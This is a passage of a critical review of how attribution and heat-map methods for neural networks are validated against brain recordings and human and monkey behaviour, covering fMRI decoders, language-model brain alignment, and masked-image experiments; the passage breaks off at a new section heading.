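Redundancy explains why a faithful map can leave out much of the response, but it doesn't by itself explain why the sensitivity analyses did better. A voxel that the decoder doesn't use has a slope of 0, so it shouldn't appear in a gradient map either. Thomas and colleagues suggest that sensitivity analyses identify all the voxels the decoder uses, while the other methods identify each voxel's contribution to a particular decision. For example, a voxel with a steep slope contributes almost nothing in a trial where its activity is near 0.

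A decoder can also use voxels that don't respond to the state at all. Suppose voxel A carries a signal s, which is 1 for faces and 0 otherwise, plus some noise n, and voxel B carries only the same noise:

A − B = (s + n) − n = s

The decoder needs B to cancel the noise, so a faithful explanation should mark B. The regression leaves B out because B's activity is no higher for faces.

Some evidence suggests that classifiers use noise in this way. *Noise correlations in the human brain and their impact on pattern classification* (2017) compared the weight classifiers gave each voxel with how strongly its activity correlated with that of other voxels at rest. Voxels with more shared noise tended to get higher weights. The effect was consistent across the 17 participants but tiny, with an average rank correlation of 0.045.

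But noise cancelling probably doesn't explain Thomas and colleagues' ranking. In the example, Gradient Analysis gives both voxels a score of 1 in every trial. Input × Gradient gives A a score of s + n and B a score of −n. If the noise averages out over many face trials, A's average score is 1 and B's is 0. Input × Gradient would therefore match the regression better, which is the opposite of what they found.

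### Does the removal test favour some methods?

The removal test sets voxels to 0, and some of the methods are designed to measure something very close to that. Take a decoder whose output is 3x₁ + x₂, and a scan with x₁ = 0.1 and x₂ = 2:

| | Voxel 1 | Voxel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | 1 |
| Input × Gradient | 0.3 | 2 |
| Drop in output when set to 0 | 0.3 | 2 |

Input × Gradient predicts the result of the removal test exactly, while the gradient ranks the voxels in the wrong order. If the test instead raised each voxel by 0.1, the output would rise by 0.3 for voxel 1 and 0.1 for voxel 2, and the gradient's order would be right. Both methods describe this decoder correctly, but which one looks faithful depends on the test.

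Whether a method keeps the sign of each voxel's contribution also affects its result. Suppose three voxels contribute +3, +2 and −4 to the evidence for the correct state, and the decoder is right whenever the total is above 0. A method that keeps the signs ranks the +3 voxel highest, and removing that voxel lowers the total from 1 to −2, so the decoder makes a mistake. A method that reports only sizes ranks the −4 voxel highest, and removing it raises the total to 5. Gradient Analysis and SmoothGrad drop the signs, which puts them at a disadvantage in a test that measures how far accuracy falls. This can't be the only reason the sensitivity analyses did worse, because the formulas for Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM don't take absolute values of the final scores.

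Zero is a fairly natural replacement value here, since it means the voxel showed no estimated response. But the decoder may classify a scan with many voxels set to 0 as a different mental state. Thomas and colleagues note this problem, and accuracy did sometimes fall below chance.

So their result is strong evidence against assumption 5 if faithfulness means identifying the voxels whose removal changes the decision, but weaker evidence if it means identifying the voxels to which the decoder is sensitive. Anyone using brain fit to test faithfulness would have to say which definition they mean.

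### A different ranking on structural scans

Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, tested many of the same methods on about 45,000 structural brain scans, which show anatomy instead of activity. In their simplest tasks, a network predicted a measurement of one brain region, such as the volume of the caudate nucleus. They first removed the part of the measurement that other regions could predict. When they blanked out the target region, the network's predictions lost almost all their accuracy, which confirmed that the useful information was in that region.

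SmoothGrad reliably put most of its scores in the right regions, and Input × Gradient also did well. LRP often marked unrelated regions. The fMRI study reached the opposite conclusions about the faithfulness of SmoothGrad and LRP. SmoothGrad's maps for a network that predicts age also overlapped well with regions known to change with age, so here it did well on both accuracy and plausibility.

This doesn't refute Thomas and colleagues. Siegel and colleagues used larger networks and different LRP rules, and they didn't test fMRI. Their main score is the share of a map's total that falls inside the target region, so a method isn't penalized for marking only a few of the region's voxels. They also deliberately removed the redundancy between regions. Without that step, a network might estimate the size of the hippocampus from the size of the ventricles, and nobody could tell whether a map that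 marked the ventricles was faithful or wrong. The trade-off may therefore depend on how much redundant information the scans contain.

### Comparison with the language study

Three of the methods in the fMRI study have counterparts among the four that Rahimi and colleagues tested on language models:

| Method | Fit to brain maps, fMRI decoders | Faithfulness, fMRI decoders | Brain score, language models |
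|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | higher | lower | higher |
| Input × Gradient | lower | higher | higher |
| Integrated Gradients | lower | higher | lower |

The plain gradient beat Integrated Gradients on brain fit in both studies. If the pattern of faithfulness was also the same in both, the methods with the best brain scores for GPT-2 would be the less faithful ones.

Input × Gradient is an exception to the parallel between the two studies, as it was among the better methods for language models but among the worse ones for decoders. This may be because the studies calculate it differently. In the decoder, each voxel has a single value, so multiplying the gradient by it can change both the sign and the ranking of the scores. In the language study, each word's score combines hundreds of such products and is never negative. If the embeddings of different words are of similar size, these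 scores may behave much like those from the plain gradient.

The only remaining shared comparison is between the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, and there are several reasons not to rely on it. The decoder takes brain data as input, and Thomas and colleagues attribute the trade-off to redundancy between neighbouring voxels, which carry much the same information. The words of a story are less interchangeable, so a faithful explanation of a language model may be less likely to leave out words that matter to a listener.

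The two studies also measure brain fit differently. Thomas and colleagues compare two finished maps of the brain, whereas the language-model study computes a brain score from a regression that can weight each column of attributions freely. That study also has no faithfulness scores, so it could have shown only the brain-fit side of the trade-off.

Rankings of attribution methods also change with the kind of data. When Siegel and colleagues ran the same implementations on ordinary photographs, LRP did well and SmoothGrad did worse, roughly the reverse of the result for brain scans. The faithfulness ranking for fMRI decoders is therefore a poor guide to the one for GPT-2.

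### Which method to use

Thomas and colleagues recommend reference-based attributions for researchers who want to know how a decoder reaches its decisions. Their first choice is DeepLift SHAP, with DeepLift as an alternative that needs less computation and Integrated Gradients for networks on which DeepLift is hard to run. For researchers who use the decoder only as a tool to learn how mental states relate to brain activity, they recommend sensitivity analyses, especially Guided Backpropagation for convolutional networks and Gradient Analysis for networks built from other kinds of units.

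The advice about decoders follows from the removal test, with the reservations above. The advice about brain activity is harder to accept. It favours methods that best reproduce a standard regression, but a researcher who wants that result can run the regression. A decoder is most useful when it detects patterns the regression misses, such as those spread across several voxels, and a method chosen for its agreement with the regression may be worse at showing them. Thomas and colleagues recommend comparing any explanation with a standard analysis, and they think simpler decoders would be enough for many studies with few mental states and up to about a hundred people.

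The same problem affects other attempts to validate heat maps. *Quantifying Deep Learning Interpretability in Alzheimer's Disease Research* (Wang, Honnorat and colleagues, 2025) uses a map from a large meta-analysis as the ground truth for explanations of a network that detects Alzheimer's disease. Overlap with this map shows whether an explanation agrees with what is known about the disease, but the network may have used only some of the affected regions, or something else entirely.

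Thomas and colleagues give an example from chest X-rays. Networks trained to detect pneumonia did worse on images from new hospitals. Their heat maps were medically implausible, which led researchers to discover that the networks had learned to recognise which hospital and department an image came from.

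## Whether the model and the brain rely on the same words

Like the X-ray networks, a language model could make good predictions from parts of the input that matter little to a person. Assumption 1 rules this out by requiring the model and the brain to rely on the same words to a similar degree. In *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution*, Proietti, Capobianco and Toneva (2026) tested a similar assumption. They compared the words a language model uses to predict the next word with the words it uses to predict a reader's brain activity, and found that the two sets are mostly different.

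### From the brain-prediction error back to the words

Rahimi and colleagues used next-word attributions as features for predicting brain activity. Proietti and colleagues instead predicted brain activity from activations, in the usual way, and then used attribution to explain that prediction.

They first fit an ordinary encoding model to the activations from one layer. For each word in a story, the language model receives the 640 words ending with that word, and the regression uses the average activations for each of four successive scans.

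They then attach the fitted regression to the language model as an extra layer. Text goes in at one end and predicted brain activity comes out at the other, so an attribution method can treat the whole chain as one network and work back from the voxels to the words. The output it explains is the prediction error:

error = average over voxels of (y − ŷ)²

where y is a voxel's recorded activity and ŷ is the predicted activity. A word scores high if it has a large effect on this error.

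For comparison, the researchers give the language model the same text, measure how badly it predicts the next word, and use the same method to attribute that error to the words. Each scan therefore has two lists of word scores, one for predicting brain activity and one for predicting the next word.

The main recordings come from eight people who read a chapter of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* in the scanner, one word every half second. The scanner recorded one scan every two seconds, so each scan covers four words and word rate can't be a confound in this dataset. In the second dataset, nine people read 11 stories from *The Moth Radio Hour*, a storytelling podcast.

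The five main models have between 1 and 2 billion parameters. Falcon3-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama3.2-1B are transformers. Mamba-1.4B carries forward a running summary of the text instead of using attention. Zamba2-1.2B combines the two designs. The main attribution method is Integrated Gradients, and the researchers repeated the analysis with Gradient × Input and SmoothGrad.

### How much the lists overlap

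To compare the lists, Proietti and colleagues take from each one the smallest set of words that accounts for a given share of the total score. They then divide the number of words in both sets by the number in at least one:

overlap = |brain set ∩ next-word set| / |brain set ∪ next-word set|

Suppose the text is "every summer we rowed it across the lake to buy" and the next word is "bread". The two lists might look like this (invented) example:

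| | summer | rowed | lake | to | buy | other words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-word list | 5% | 10% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 5% |
| Brain list | 10% | 35% | 25% | 5% | 15% | 10% |

Reaching 70% of the total takes two words from the next-word list ("buy" and "to") and three from the brain list ("rowed", "lake" and "buy"). These two sets share one of their four distinct words, so the overlap is 0.25.

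In the Harry Potter data, the overlap was only about 0.1 to 0.2 for sets covering up to 10% of the total score. If the two sets are the same size, an overlap of 0.1 means they share 18% of their words, and 0.2 means they share a third. Random sets of the same sizes had almost no overlap at these thresholds, because each set contains only a few words out of hundreds. For larger sets, covering up to 80% of the total score, the overlap was roughly 1.5 to 2 times the random level. It exceeded 0.8 only at 98%, when both sets include most of the text.

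The lists are therefore related, but their top words mostly differ. The result was the same for the Moth stories and for the other two attribution methods.

### Where the important words are, and what kind of words they are

The next-word lists concentrate on the last few words of the text and the very first ones. The brain lists spread their weight over a wider stretch of recent words and usually give less to the beginning. When Proietti and colleagues shortened the text to 80 words for two of the models, the next-word scores peaked at the five most recent words and again 75 to 80 words back. The brain scores had one broad peak, about 12 words back.

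When the researchers moved the start of the input, the peak moved with it. The peak therefore seems to reflect how a language model handles the start of its input, whichever word is there. A reader's brain has no such starting point in the middle of a chapter, so this part of a next-word explanation probably has no counterpart in the brain, even if the explanation is perfectly faithful to the model. This mismatch is a failure of assumption 2, and it could also affect Rahimi and colleagues' ten-word windows, where the highest-scoring words were mostly at the beginning or end.

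The broad peak in the brain lists may come partly from the set-up. The encoding model uses the activations of all 16 words in four scans, with four words per scan, while the next-word list explains a single prediction. Adding up the next-word scores for 16 successive predictions would make the comparison fairer. But the peak was still broader with only one scan, so this can't be the whole explanation.

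Some of the results for position also depend on the attribution method. With SmoothGrad, the brain lists gave *more* weight to the beginning than the next-word lists did in three of the five models. Llama3.2-1B, which had the highest brain score, showed a strange pattern in which importance rose and fell repeatedly with distance. This pattern disappeared with SmoothGrad, with shorter texts and with the Moth stories.

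The results for type of word were more consistent. The Harry Potter dataset labels each word's meaning, grammar and role in the story, such as naming a character or describing speech. Grammatical features had more weight in the next-word lists, while meaning and story features had more weight in the brain lists. When the sets covered 60% of the total score, the brain sets contained about 28% of the meaning features, compared with about 13% for the next-word sets.

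Part of that gap comes from the length of the sets. In the middle and late layers, the brain scores were spread over more words, so the brain sets were longer and contained more features of every kind. But length can't explain why the next-word sets favour grammar over meaning.

### Is the brain list reliable?

Low overlap could mean that the two predictions rely on different words, or that at least one of the lists is wrong. Proietti and colleagues checked this by replacing the top-ranked words with random words from the chapter and comparing the damage to the damage from replacing randomly chosen words.

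The next-word lists passed easily, since replacing their top words made next-word prediction much worse, while replacing random words had little effect. For the brain lists, replacing even random words lowered the brain score sharply. Replacing the top words lowered it at least as much in every case, but significantly more in only some.

The researchers conclude that brain prediction depends on many words together, so replacing words anywhere in the text worsens the prediction. That is plausible, but an inaccurate ranking of the words would produce much the same result, because replacing its top words would be like replacing random ones.

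The experiment with shorter texts gives more reason for doubt. For two models, the researchers compared lists made from 640 words of text with lists made from 80. The next-word lists agreed well, with a rank correlation of about 0.8 and an overlap above 0.5 at every threshold. The brain lists had a rank correlation of about 0.44 and an overlap below 0.1 at every threshold under 80%. So a brain list can have less in common with another brain list for the same passage than with a next-word list.

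Proietti and colleagues see this as flexible use of context. Noise in the recordings could be another cause, because the pipeline explains the prediction error and not the prediction. The slope of the squared error for one voxel is

slope of (y − ŷ)² = −2(y − ŷ) × slope of ŷ

With Gradient × Input, a voxel therefore contributes nothing to the word scores if the encoding model predicts it perfectly, and a lot if the model predicts it badly. In fMRI, much of the error is noise. Integrated Gradients partly avoids the problem by comparing the error for the real text with the error for a blank one, but both errors still include the noise in y.

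Noise should mostly average out over a whole chapter, so the findings about types of word are more trustworthy than the list for any single scan. The overlap, however, depends on those single lists. It would be useful to compare it with the overlap between two readers' brain lists for the same passage. If that were also 0.2, an overlap of 0.2 with the next-word list would not be evidence of a difference.

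### What a low overlap would mean

If the low overlap is real, a faithful explanation of next-word prediction need not include the words that make the model's activations fit the brain. In the example above, the model expects "bread" mostly because of "buy", while the reader's brain activity may have more to do with rowing across a lake. An attribution method that wrongly gave "rowed" and "lake" more weight might therefore get a higher brain score than an accurate one.

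The words that matter for predicting the next word can differ from those that matter for predicting brain activity, even though both predictions start from the same activations. A layer of Gemma-2B has 2,048 activations per word, and the part of the model that predicts the next word can use different information from them than the regression that predicts voxels does. Proietti and colleagues describe brain prediction as a different readout of shared representations. A high brain score for the activations is therefore weak evidence that next-word attributions will match the brain.

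None of this shows which words the readers' brains relied on. The pipeline explains an encoding model, so the brain list will omit a word that matters to a reader but leaves no usable trace in the language model's activations. The regression can also rely on a substitute. If "boat" and "lake" always appear close together in a story, it may use "lake" to predict a response to "boat". Proietti and colleagues compared two uses of one language model, so this is an indirect test of assumption 1.

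The brain lists also combine every voxel in the brain. *Back to the Feature*, a study of recordings from electrodes on the brain during a spoken story, found that different features of a language model predict activity in the superior temporal gyrus than in the inferior frontal gyrus. So a brain list for a single region might overlap more with the next-word list than the combined list does.

### Training a model to predict the brain badly

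Other experiments test whether language models and brains share any processing. If they do, making a model less like the brain might also make it worse at language. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (Merlin and Toneva, 2026) tests this with BERT, GPT-2 and Llama3.2-1B, using the same two sets of recordings.

During training, one added layer learns to predict brain activity from the language model's activations. Another, called a gradient reversal layer, flips the sign of the corrections that pass back into the language model. As the first layer continues learning to predict brain activity, the language model learns to remove the information that layer uses. Ordinary language training continues at the same time so that the model still predicts words well.

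The control models went through the same procedure with the scans in shuffled order, so there was no real link between text and brain to remove. Merlin and Toneva kept only the pairs in which the first model predicted the brain significantly worse than its control but predicted words about equally well. They then tested both models in each pair on more than 200 language datasets by training small classifiers on the models' activations, for instance to identify a word's part of speech.

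Across the combinations of model and recordings, the controls won significantly more often. The differences were significant for BERT and Llama but fell just short of significance for GPT-2 with the Harry Potter data (p = 0.055). GPT-2 with the Moth data gave inconsistent results, perhaps because the training had clearly lowered its brain scores for only three participants. In the opposite experiment, models trained to improve their brain predictions beat the controls in all six combinations and the original models in most comparisons.

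This is good evidence that the information in a model that predicts brain activity also helps the model with language tasks, but weaker evidence that brains and models use that information in the same way. Brain activity during reading varies with grammar and meaning, so training a model to hide whatever predicts brain activity will probably hide some grammar and meaning too. The shuffled control doesn't address this problem, because shuffled scans give the model nothing meaningful to hide.

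A more demanding control would use the same training to hide something calculated from the text alone, such as sentence length or a word's position in the sentence. Those simple features explained much of the brain scores that Hadidi and colleagues examined. If hiding them did as much damage, the result would reflect the loss of useful information in general rather than anything specific to brains. Even a clear result would only be about the models' activations, which can't establish assumption 1 on their own.

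### Brain scores stop rising early in training

If brains and models process language alike, one might expect brain scores to keep rising as models improve. *From Language to Cognition* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) measured brain scores at 34 stages throughout the training of eight models from Pythia, a family of language models with publicly available copies saved during training. It used five sets of brain recordings and tested on stories or topics that were not used to fit the regression.

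Brain scores hardly changed over the first 128 million tokens of text. They then rose sharply, peaked between 2 and 8 billion tokens, and levelled off or declined for the rest of the 300 billion.

AlKhamissi and colleagues compared this curve with the curves for two kinds of language skill. Formal competence is knowledge of the rules of a language, such as choosing "the keys are" over "the keys is". Functional competence is using language to deal with the world, which takes factual knowledge and reasoning. Formal competence levelled off at around 4 billion tokens, much like the brain scores, while functional competence continued to improve. Formal competence was also the better statistical predictor of brain scores.

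Up to about 2 billion training tokens, models that predicted the next word better had higher brain scores, but this relationship then faded. The link between brain scores and how well a model's errors matched people's reading times also faded, and in the larger models it eventually became negative.

A later experiment, reported in *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026), tracked the difference between brain scores in the left and right hemispheres during training. In English, this difference emerged together with formal competence. In French and Chinese, which the model had seen much less of, both emerged later. This partly answers the objection that any two curves that rise early and then flatten will look related, because coincidence is less likely when both curves shift together across languages.

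Simple confounds such as word position are also unlikely to have caused the sharp rise, since even an untrained model has access to them. But they may well explain where the curve starts. Untrained models already reached about half the brain score of trained ones, and those that add a word's position directly to its embedding scored higher than other untrained models.

These results support a limited version of assumption 1. Models and brains seem to share information about the form of language, but much of what models learn later may have no counterpart in the brain's language areas. Llama3.2-1B was trained on up to 9 trillion tokens, more than a thousand times the amount at which Pythia's brain scores peaked. If such a model completes "The capital of Australia is" correctly, the explanation involves factual knowledge, so activity in the language areas would be a poor standard for judging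 that explanation. Models also learn to predict line breaks, an example from *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) that has even less to do with a listener.

This is in some tension with the finding that brain lists favour meaning over grammar. Proietti and colleagues point out that formal competence, as usually defined, includes some knowledge of meaning, and that they didn't test the distinction between formal and functional skills. The two findings also concern different things, since a model may need a good grasp of grammar to represent a sentence even if most of the variation that matters for predicting the brain comes from the content words.

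### Equal scores can hide different patterns

All of this evidence relies on brain scores to measure how similar a model is to the brain. In *Only Brains Align with Brains*, Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues argue that ordinary scores can't support claims that a model computes the way the brain does. They tested 47 vision models against fMRI recordings of ten people watching more than 1,000 three-second videos.

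Very different models got practically the same scores. One had learned from video alone, another from pictures with captions and a third from the three-dimensional layout of scenes. With a linear encoding model, the best of them predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as another person's brain activity did. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, 2025) had proposed this standard for models of the brain, under which a model should differ from a brain no more than brains differ from each other.

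Höfling and colleagues added a stricter requirement. A model of one brain region should also fit the *other* regions to the degree that the real region does. Take V1, the first area of the cortex to process what we see. One person's V1 predicts another person's V1 well and more distant areas less well. Two models can tie on V1 and still differ on the rest, as in this invented example:

| Used for the prediction | Score on V1 | Score on a nearby area | Score on a distant area | Correlation with the first row |
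|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another person's V1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | – |
| Model A | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.99 |
| Model B | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.50 |

Model B is a good tool for predicting V1, but it doesn't behave like V1.

The measured brain patterns were very consistent from person to person, and no model matched them as well as another person's brain did. The V-JEPA 2 models, which had the highest overall scores, matched the patterns of most regions poorly. For this part of the analysis, the researchers mainly used a different measure of fit, which compares how similar the model's responses to two videos are with how similar the brain's responses are.

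The experiment used vision models, so it doesn't settle the question for language models. Jia's audit included a similar requirement for language models, and none met it, although the audit's controls were hard to beat. But the argument against inferring similar computation from a high score doesn't depend on the type of model, so it applies to AlKhamissi and colleagues' curves as much as to a ranking of attribution methods.

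Höfling and colleagues also call for experiments that test causes. For assumption 1, researchers could take a text that people read and replace a word that the model relies on heavily, then a similar word that it barely uses. They would check whether the first change affects readers' brain activity more than the second.

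## Turning explanations into new stimuli for people and monkeys

For photographs, researchers have already tested explanations with causal experiments. If a heat map marks the pixels that matter for recognising an object, a picture showing only those pixels should be almost as easy to recognise as the original. An experimenter can show people that picture and judge the explanation by how well they recognise the object. This is the strongest version of the proposal to check explanations against people and animals, because the experimenter changes what the viewer sees instead of looking for correlations in existing recordings.

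Langlois, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Passive Attention in Artificial Neural Networks Predicts Human Visual Selectivity*, tried a simple form of this. They used six tasks, such as rating how recognisable small patches are, to map which parts of 25 photographs matter to people. The best-matching network maps came from AlexNet, an early image network, using SmoothGrad combined with Guided Backpropagation. These maps had a correlation of 0.71 with what the six human maps had in common. In a further experiment, people found photographs masked with network maps easier to recognise than photographs with control masks.

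The choice of attribution method explained 36% of the variation in how well the maps matched people, and the choice of network explained 25%. So a map's resemblance to a human one may come partly from the method rather than from what the network used.

### From a heat map to a masked photograph

In *MAPS*, Muzellec, Alghetaa and colleagues (2025) developed the idea into a general procedure. The team includes Kar and Kornblith, two of the three researchers who in 2022 proposed checking explanations against primates.

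The procedure starts with an attribution map for a network's decision about a photograph. The researchers rank the pixels by the absolute value of their scores, keep the top few per cent (5%, for example) and paint the rest grey.

They then measure how often people or networks recognise the object in each masked image. A person sees the image for a tenth of a second, then a grey screen for another tenth, and chooses between two objects, such as a dog and a bird. With ten kinds of object, each image has nine possible wrong answers, and its accuracy is the average over all nine.

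High accuracy is not enough for a mask to count as a good explanation. The images that people find hard should also be the same ones before and after masking. This invented example shows the difference:

| Photograph | Accuracy on original | Accuracy with mask A | Accuracy with mask B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra in an open field | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Dog in the shade | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Bird behind branches | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.98 |

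Mask B gives higher accuracy on average but reverses the order of difficulty, so it probably shows people something they don't normally rely on. Muzellec and colleagues measure how well a mask preserves that order by correlating accuracy on the original images with accuracy on the masked ones. They call this correlation consistency.

They first tried two masks that don't involve a network. For one, they cut out the object by hand and removed the background. People's accuracy was 0.93, but consistency was only 0.38. For the other, they used Bubbles, an older technique in which people see a photograph through randomly placed holes and researchers work out which holes helped. At one cutoff, accuracy was 0.83 and consistency was 0.56.

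Muzellec and colleagues conclude that the object alone is a poor explanation of how people recognise these photographs. That may be right, but average accuracy is 0.93, so accuracy on most images is close to perfect. The differences between images are therefore small and hard to distinguish from noise, which lowers the correlation.

Bubbles also required many trials, about 36,000 to find the important regions of 40 photographs and another 10,000 to test the resulting masks. MAPS aims to get equally good masks from a network.

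### Calibration on pairs of networks

Twelve attribution methods give twelve different masks, and nobody can compute a person's attribution map to check which mask is closest to it. Muzellec and colleagues therefore did a trial run on pairs of networks, where they could compute the maps of both.

They used 11 networks. Each served in turn as the target, which stands in for the person. For each target, they chose the network whose image-by-image performance was most similar as its reference. For ResNet-50, a widely used image network, this was VGG19, with a correlation of 0.74.

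They then applied each method to both networks and measured how similar the two maps A were:

similarity = 1 / (‖A_reference − A_target‖₂ + 0.00000001)

The double bars stand for the distance between the maps, the square root of the sum of the squared differences between pixels. The tiny number prevents division by zero. This measure gave a known ranking of the 12 methods by how similar they made the two networks look.

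The next step was to recover that ranking without using the target's maps. The researchers masked the photographs with the reference's maps, gave the masked images to both networks, and correlated the networks' accuracies across images. With three methods, the results might look like this (invented) example:

| Method | Distance between maps | Similarity | Correlation of accuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
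| A | 2 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| B | 4 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| C | 5 | 0.20 | 0.66 |

The last two columns rank the methods in the same order, so the calibration succeeds. In people, researchers can measure accuracy on masked images but not the maps. Here, the accuracy was enough to infer a fact about the maps.

For ResNet-50, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.70, and the procedure also worked for most of the other networks. In an earlier version, *Evaluating the Alignment of Machine and Human Explanations in Visual Object Recognition*, Alghetaa, Kornblith and Kar (2024) found a correlation of 0.65 with ResNet-50 and AlexNet.

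These figures are inflated, at least in the 2025 version, because Muzellec and colleagues report the best result over all the cutoffs they tried. They list 12 cutoffs, from 1% to 50% of pixels. If the two rankings of 12 methods were unrelated, their correlation would have a standard deviation of about 0.30, and the best of 12 independent attempts would average about 0.49. Neighbouring cutoffs give similar masks, so the real inflation is smaller, but the fair baseline for 0.70 is still well above 0.

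To choose a method for the human experiment, the researchers averaged each method's correlations of accuracies over all pairs of networks. Noise Tunnel Saliency, another name for SmoothGrad, had the highest average at 0.73, and Deconvolution, a relative of Guided Backpropagation, had the lowest at 0.66.

All 12 methods therefore lie within 0.07 of each other. A single correlation of this size over 80 images has a standard error of 0.05 or 0.06. The averages are more reliable, and in a separate comparison SmoothGrad masks also preserved networks' behaviour on the original photographs better than Deconvolution masks did (p < 0.001). But the order of the ten methods between these two means little. For example, Integrated Gradients ranked near the top here and was one of the two weaker methods in Rahimi and colleagues' language study, but the gaps are too small for the two results to conflict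 much.

### A method that always draws the outline

The calibration tests whether behaviour can reveal how similar two networks' maps are. This is reasonable to test, but similar maps are not necessarily faithful.

A thirteenth method that ignored the network and ran an edge detector on the photograph would draw the same outline of the zebra for every network. The distance between any two networks' maps would be 0 and the similarity would be 1 divided by 0.00000001, or 100 million, so the edge detector would rank first by a huge margin. If the two networks also found the same outlines easy to recognise, it would do well on the behavioural measure too. Some real attribution methods also produce much the same map whatever the network's weights.

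Conversely, a faithful method could score badly because the networks themselves differ. If one network recognises huskies by their faces and another by the snow around them, faithful maps of the two should be very different. The calibration would then give the method a low similarity score even though its maps were correct. Choosing pairs of networks that behave alike makes this less likely, but such networks can still rely on different features.

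The distance formula is also sensitive to the scale of a method's scores, which has nothing to do with which pixels matter. In a thesis on an earlier version of the project, *Probing Human Visual Strategies Using Explainability Methods for Artificial Neural Networks*, Al-Ghetaa (2024) notes that one method's scores might run from −1 to 1 and another's from 0 to 250. Multiplying every score by ten makes the distance ten times larger without changing the pixels' ranking. Muzellec and colleagues describe putting maps on a common scale for a different analysis but not for this one.

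A common scale wouldn't entirely solve the problem. If two maps each give a score of 1 to a different pixel and 0 to all the others, the distance between them is √2, or about 1.4. If two maps spread their scores over the whole object and differ by 0.2 at each of 100 pixels, the distance is 2. By this formula, the first two maps are more similar, even though they highlight no pixel in common.

The behavioural measure has its own weakness. If a mask hides the zebra completely in one photograph and leaves it visible in another, any two competent networks will fail on the first and succeed on the second. Their accuracies will be correlated even if they use quite different features.

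Two of the other checks on networks are relevant to the outline problem. The first found that maps varied far more between attribution methods than between retrained copies of the same network. This doesn't rule out an edge detector, because its maps wouldn't vary between copies at all. The copies were also probably very similar, since the researchers retrained only the final layer.

The second check is more useful. ConvNeXt, another of the 11 networks, kept its accuracy better with SmoothGrad masks than with Deconvolution masks as the researchers hid more pixels. This is a version of the sufficiency test, so it is evidence that SmoothGrad is more faithful. But a good outline of the object might preserve accuracy just as well. Adding an edge detector and a network with random weights to the comparison would show how much of SmoothGrad's success depends on what the network learned, and neither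 would require new human data.

### What people saw

For the human experiment, Muzellec and colleagues used masks from ConvNeXt because its accuracies matched people's best, with a correlation of 0.53. They tested 56 people on 40 photographs held out of the calibration, using SmoothGrad and Deconvolution masks at six cutoffs.

With SmoothGrad masks, people's accuracy was still 0.84 when only 5% of the pixels were visible, compared with 0.50 for guessing. Across the cutoffs, accuracy was higher with SmoothGrad masks than with Bubbles masks (p = 0.016). With Deconvolution masks, accuracy and consistency both fell faster as the researchers hid more pixels.

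The results for consistency are weaker. SmoothGrad's advantage over Bubbles was not significant by the usual standard (p = 0.07, even with a one-sided test). SmoothGrad's consistency was lowest with 10% of pixels visible, at 0.40, about the same as the 0.38 for the cut-out objects that the researchers consider a bad explanation. With only 40 photographs, a correlation of 0.40 has a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.10 to 0.63, so many of these differences could disappear with a new set of images.

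The shape of the mask may also have helped people. The boundary between the visible pixels and the grey background can form a silhouette, so a person might recognise a zebra from the outline of its legs alone. Al-Ghetaa acknowledges this problem and says that a scrambled background would have been better. Two networks retested with such a background showed the same general pattern, but retesting people was too expensive.

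The 2025 experiment still used plain grey. The Bubbles masks had softened edges, while the explanation masks had sharp ones, so silhouettes could account for part of SmoothGrad's advantage in accuracy. Filling the visible pixels with a single flat colour would test this. If people still recognised the zebra, the shape of the mask would be enough to identify it.

Muzellec and colleagues also tested whether a network could replace the human participants. They gave the masked images to ConvNeXt and compared its accuracies with people's accuracies on the original photographs. ConvNeXt's accuracies matched these about as well as people's own accuracies on images with Bubbles masks did. Using the network instead of people would save tens of thousands of trials.

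The match was also better with SmoothGrad than with Deconvolution, but the reported statistics are inconsistent. The paper gives t = 1.888 with 5 degrees of freedom and p = 0.009. That value of t corresponds to a one-sided p of about 0.06.

These tests also treat the six cutoffs as six separate observations, although all six use the same photographs and every pixel visible at 5% is also visible at 10%. A low p-value therefore means one method did better fairly consistently across cutoffs, but it is weak evidence that the method would do better with other photographs or other people.

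Al-Ghetaa's thesis provides some independent support for SmoothGrad. It tested ten methods on each of seven networks, with 100 participants and 50 photographs. The best combination was SmoothGrad with VGG-16, for which the correlation between people's and the network's accuracies on the masked images was 0.45. This is likely to be an overestimate, because it is the highest of 70 correlations, and they are noisy: about 35,000 trials were divided among 70 sets of 50 images, or only ten per image. But it is encouraging that SmoothGrad came first again with a different network.

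The human results don't settle whether SmoothGrad is faithful, because they show only that its masks keep pixels people can use, and ConvNeXt may have used different pixels.

### What the monkeys saw

Two rhesus monkeys did the same task on a touchscreen, but they saw only the 40 original photographs. The researchers compared the monkeys' accuracies on these photographs with a ResNet-50's accuracies on masked versions. This network, trained without labelled images, had matched the monkeys best on the originals.

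SmoothGrad masks gave a better match than Deconvolution masks (p = 0.019). The best match was close to 0.79, the correlation between monkeys and people on the original photographs.

The researchers also recorded from the monkeys' inferotemporal cortex, which responds to objects, using implanted grids of 96 electrodes. They used the activity between 70 and 170 milliseconds after each photograph appeared. In the results section, they describe training decoders to identify the object from this activity and comparing the decoders' performance with the network's. In the methods section, they instead describe a regression that predicts each recording site's activity from the network's activations. Whichever analysis they used, the network's agreement with the cortex was better preserved after masking with SmoothGrad than with Deconvolution (p = 0.017).

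Masking changed only the network's input, so the experiment can't confirm Muzellec and colleagues' interpretation that the best explanations capture features that matter to the monkey's visual system. A mask that hides useful pixels degrades the network's activations, which will then agree less with almost anything, including a monkey's neurons. SmoothGrad could score best simply because its masks degrade the activations less.

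A direct test would show the masked photographs to the monkeys. If the neurons responded to a SmoothGrad mask much as they did to the original photograph, but responded differently to a Deconvolution mask with the same number of pixels, the pixels SmoothGrad marked would matter for the cortical response. A separate test would still be needed to show whether they also mattered for the network. Two monkeys would be a small sample, though not an unusual one for such recordings.

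### Writing stories for a patch of the brain

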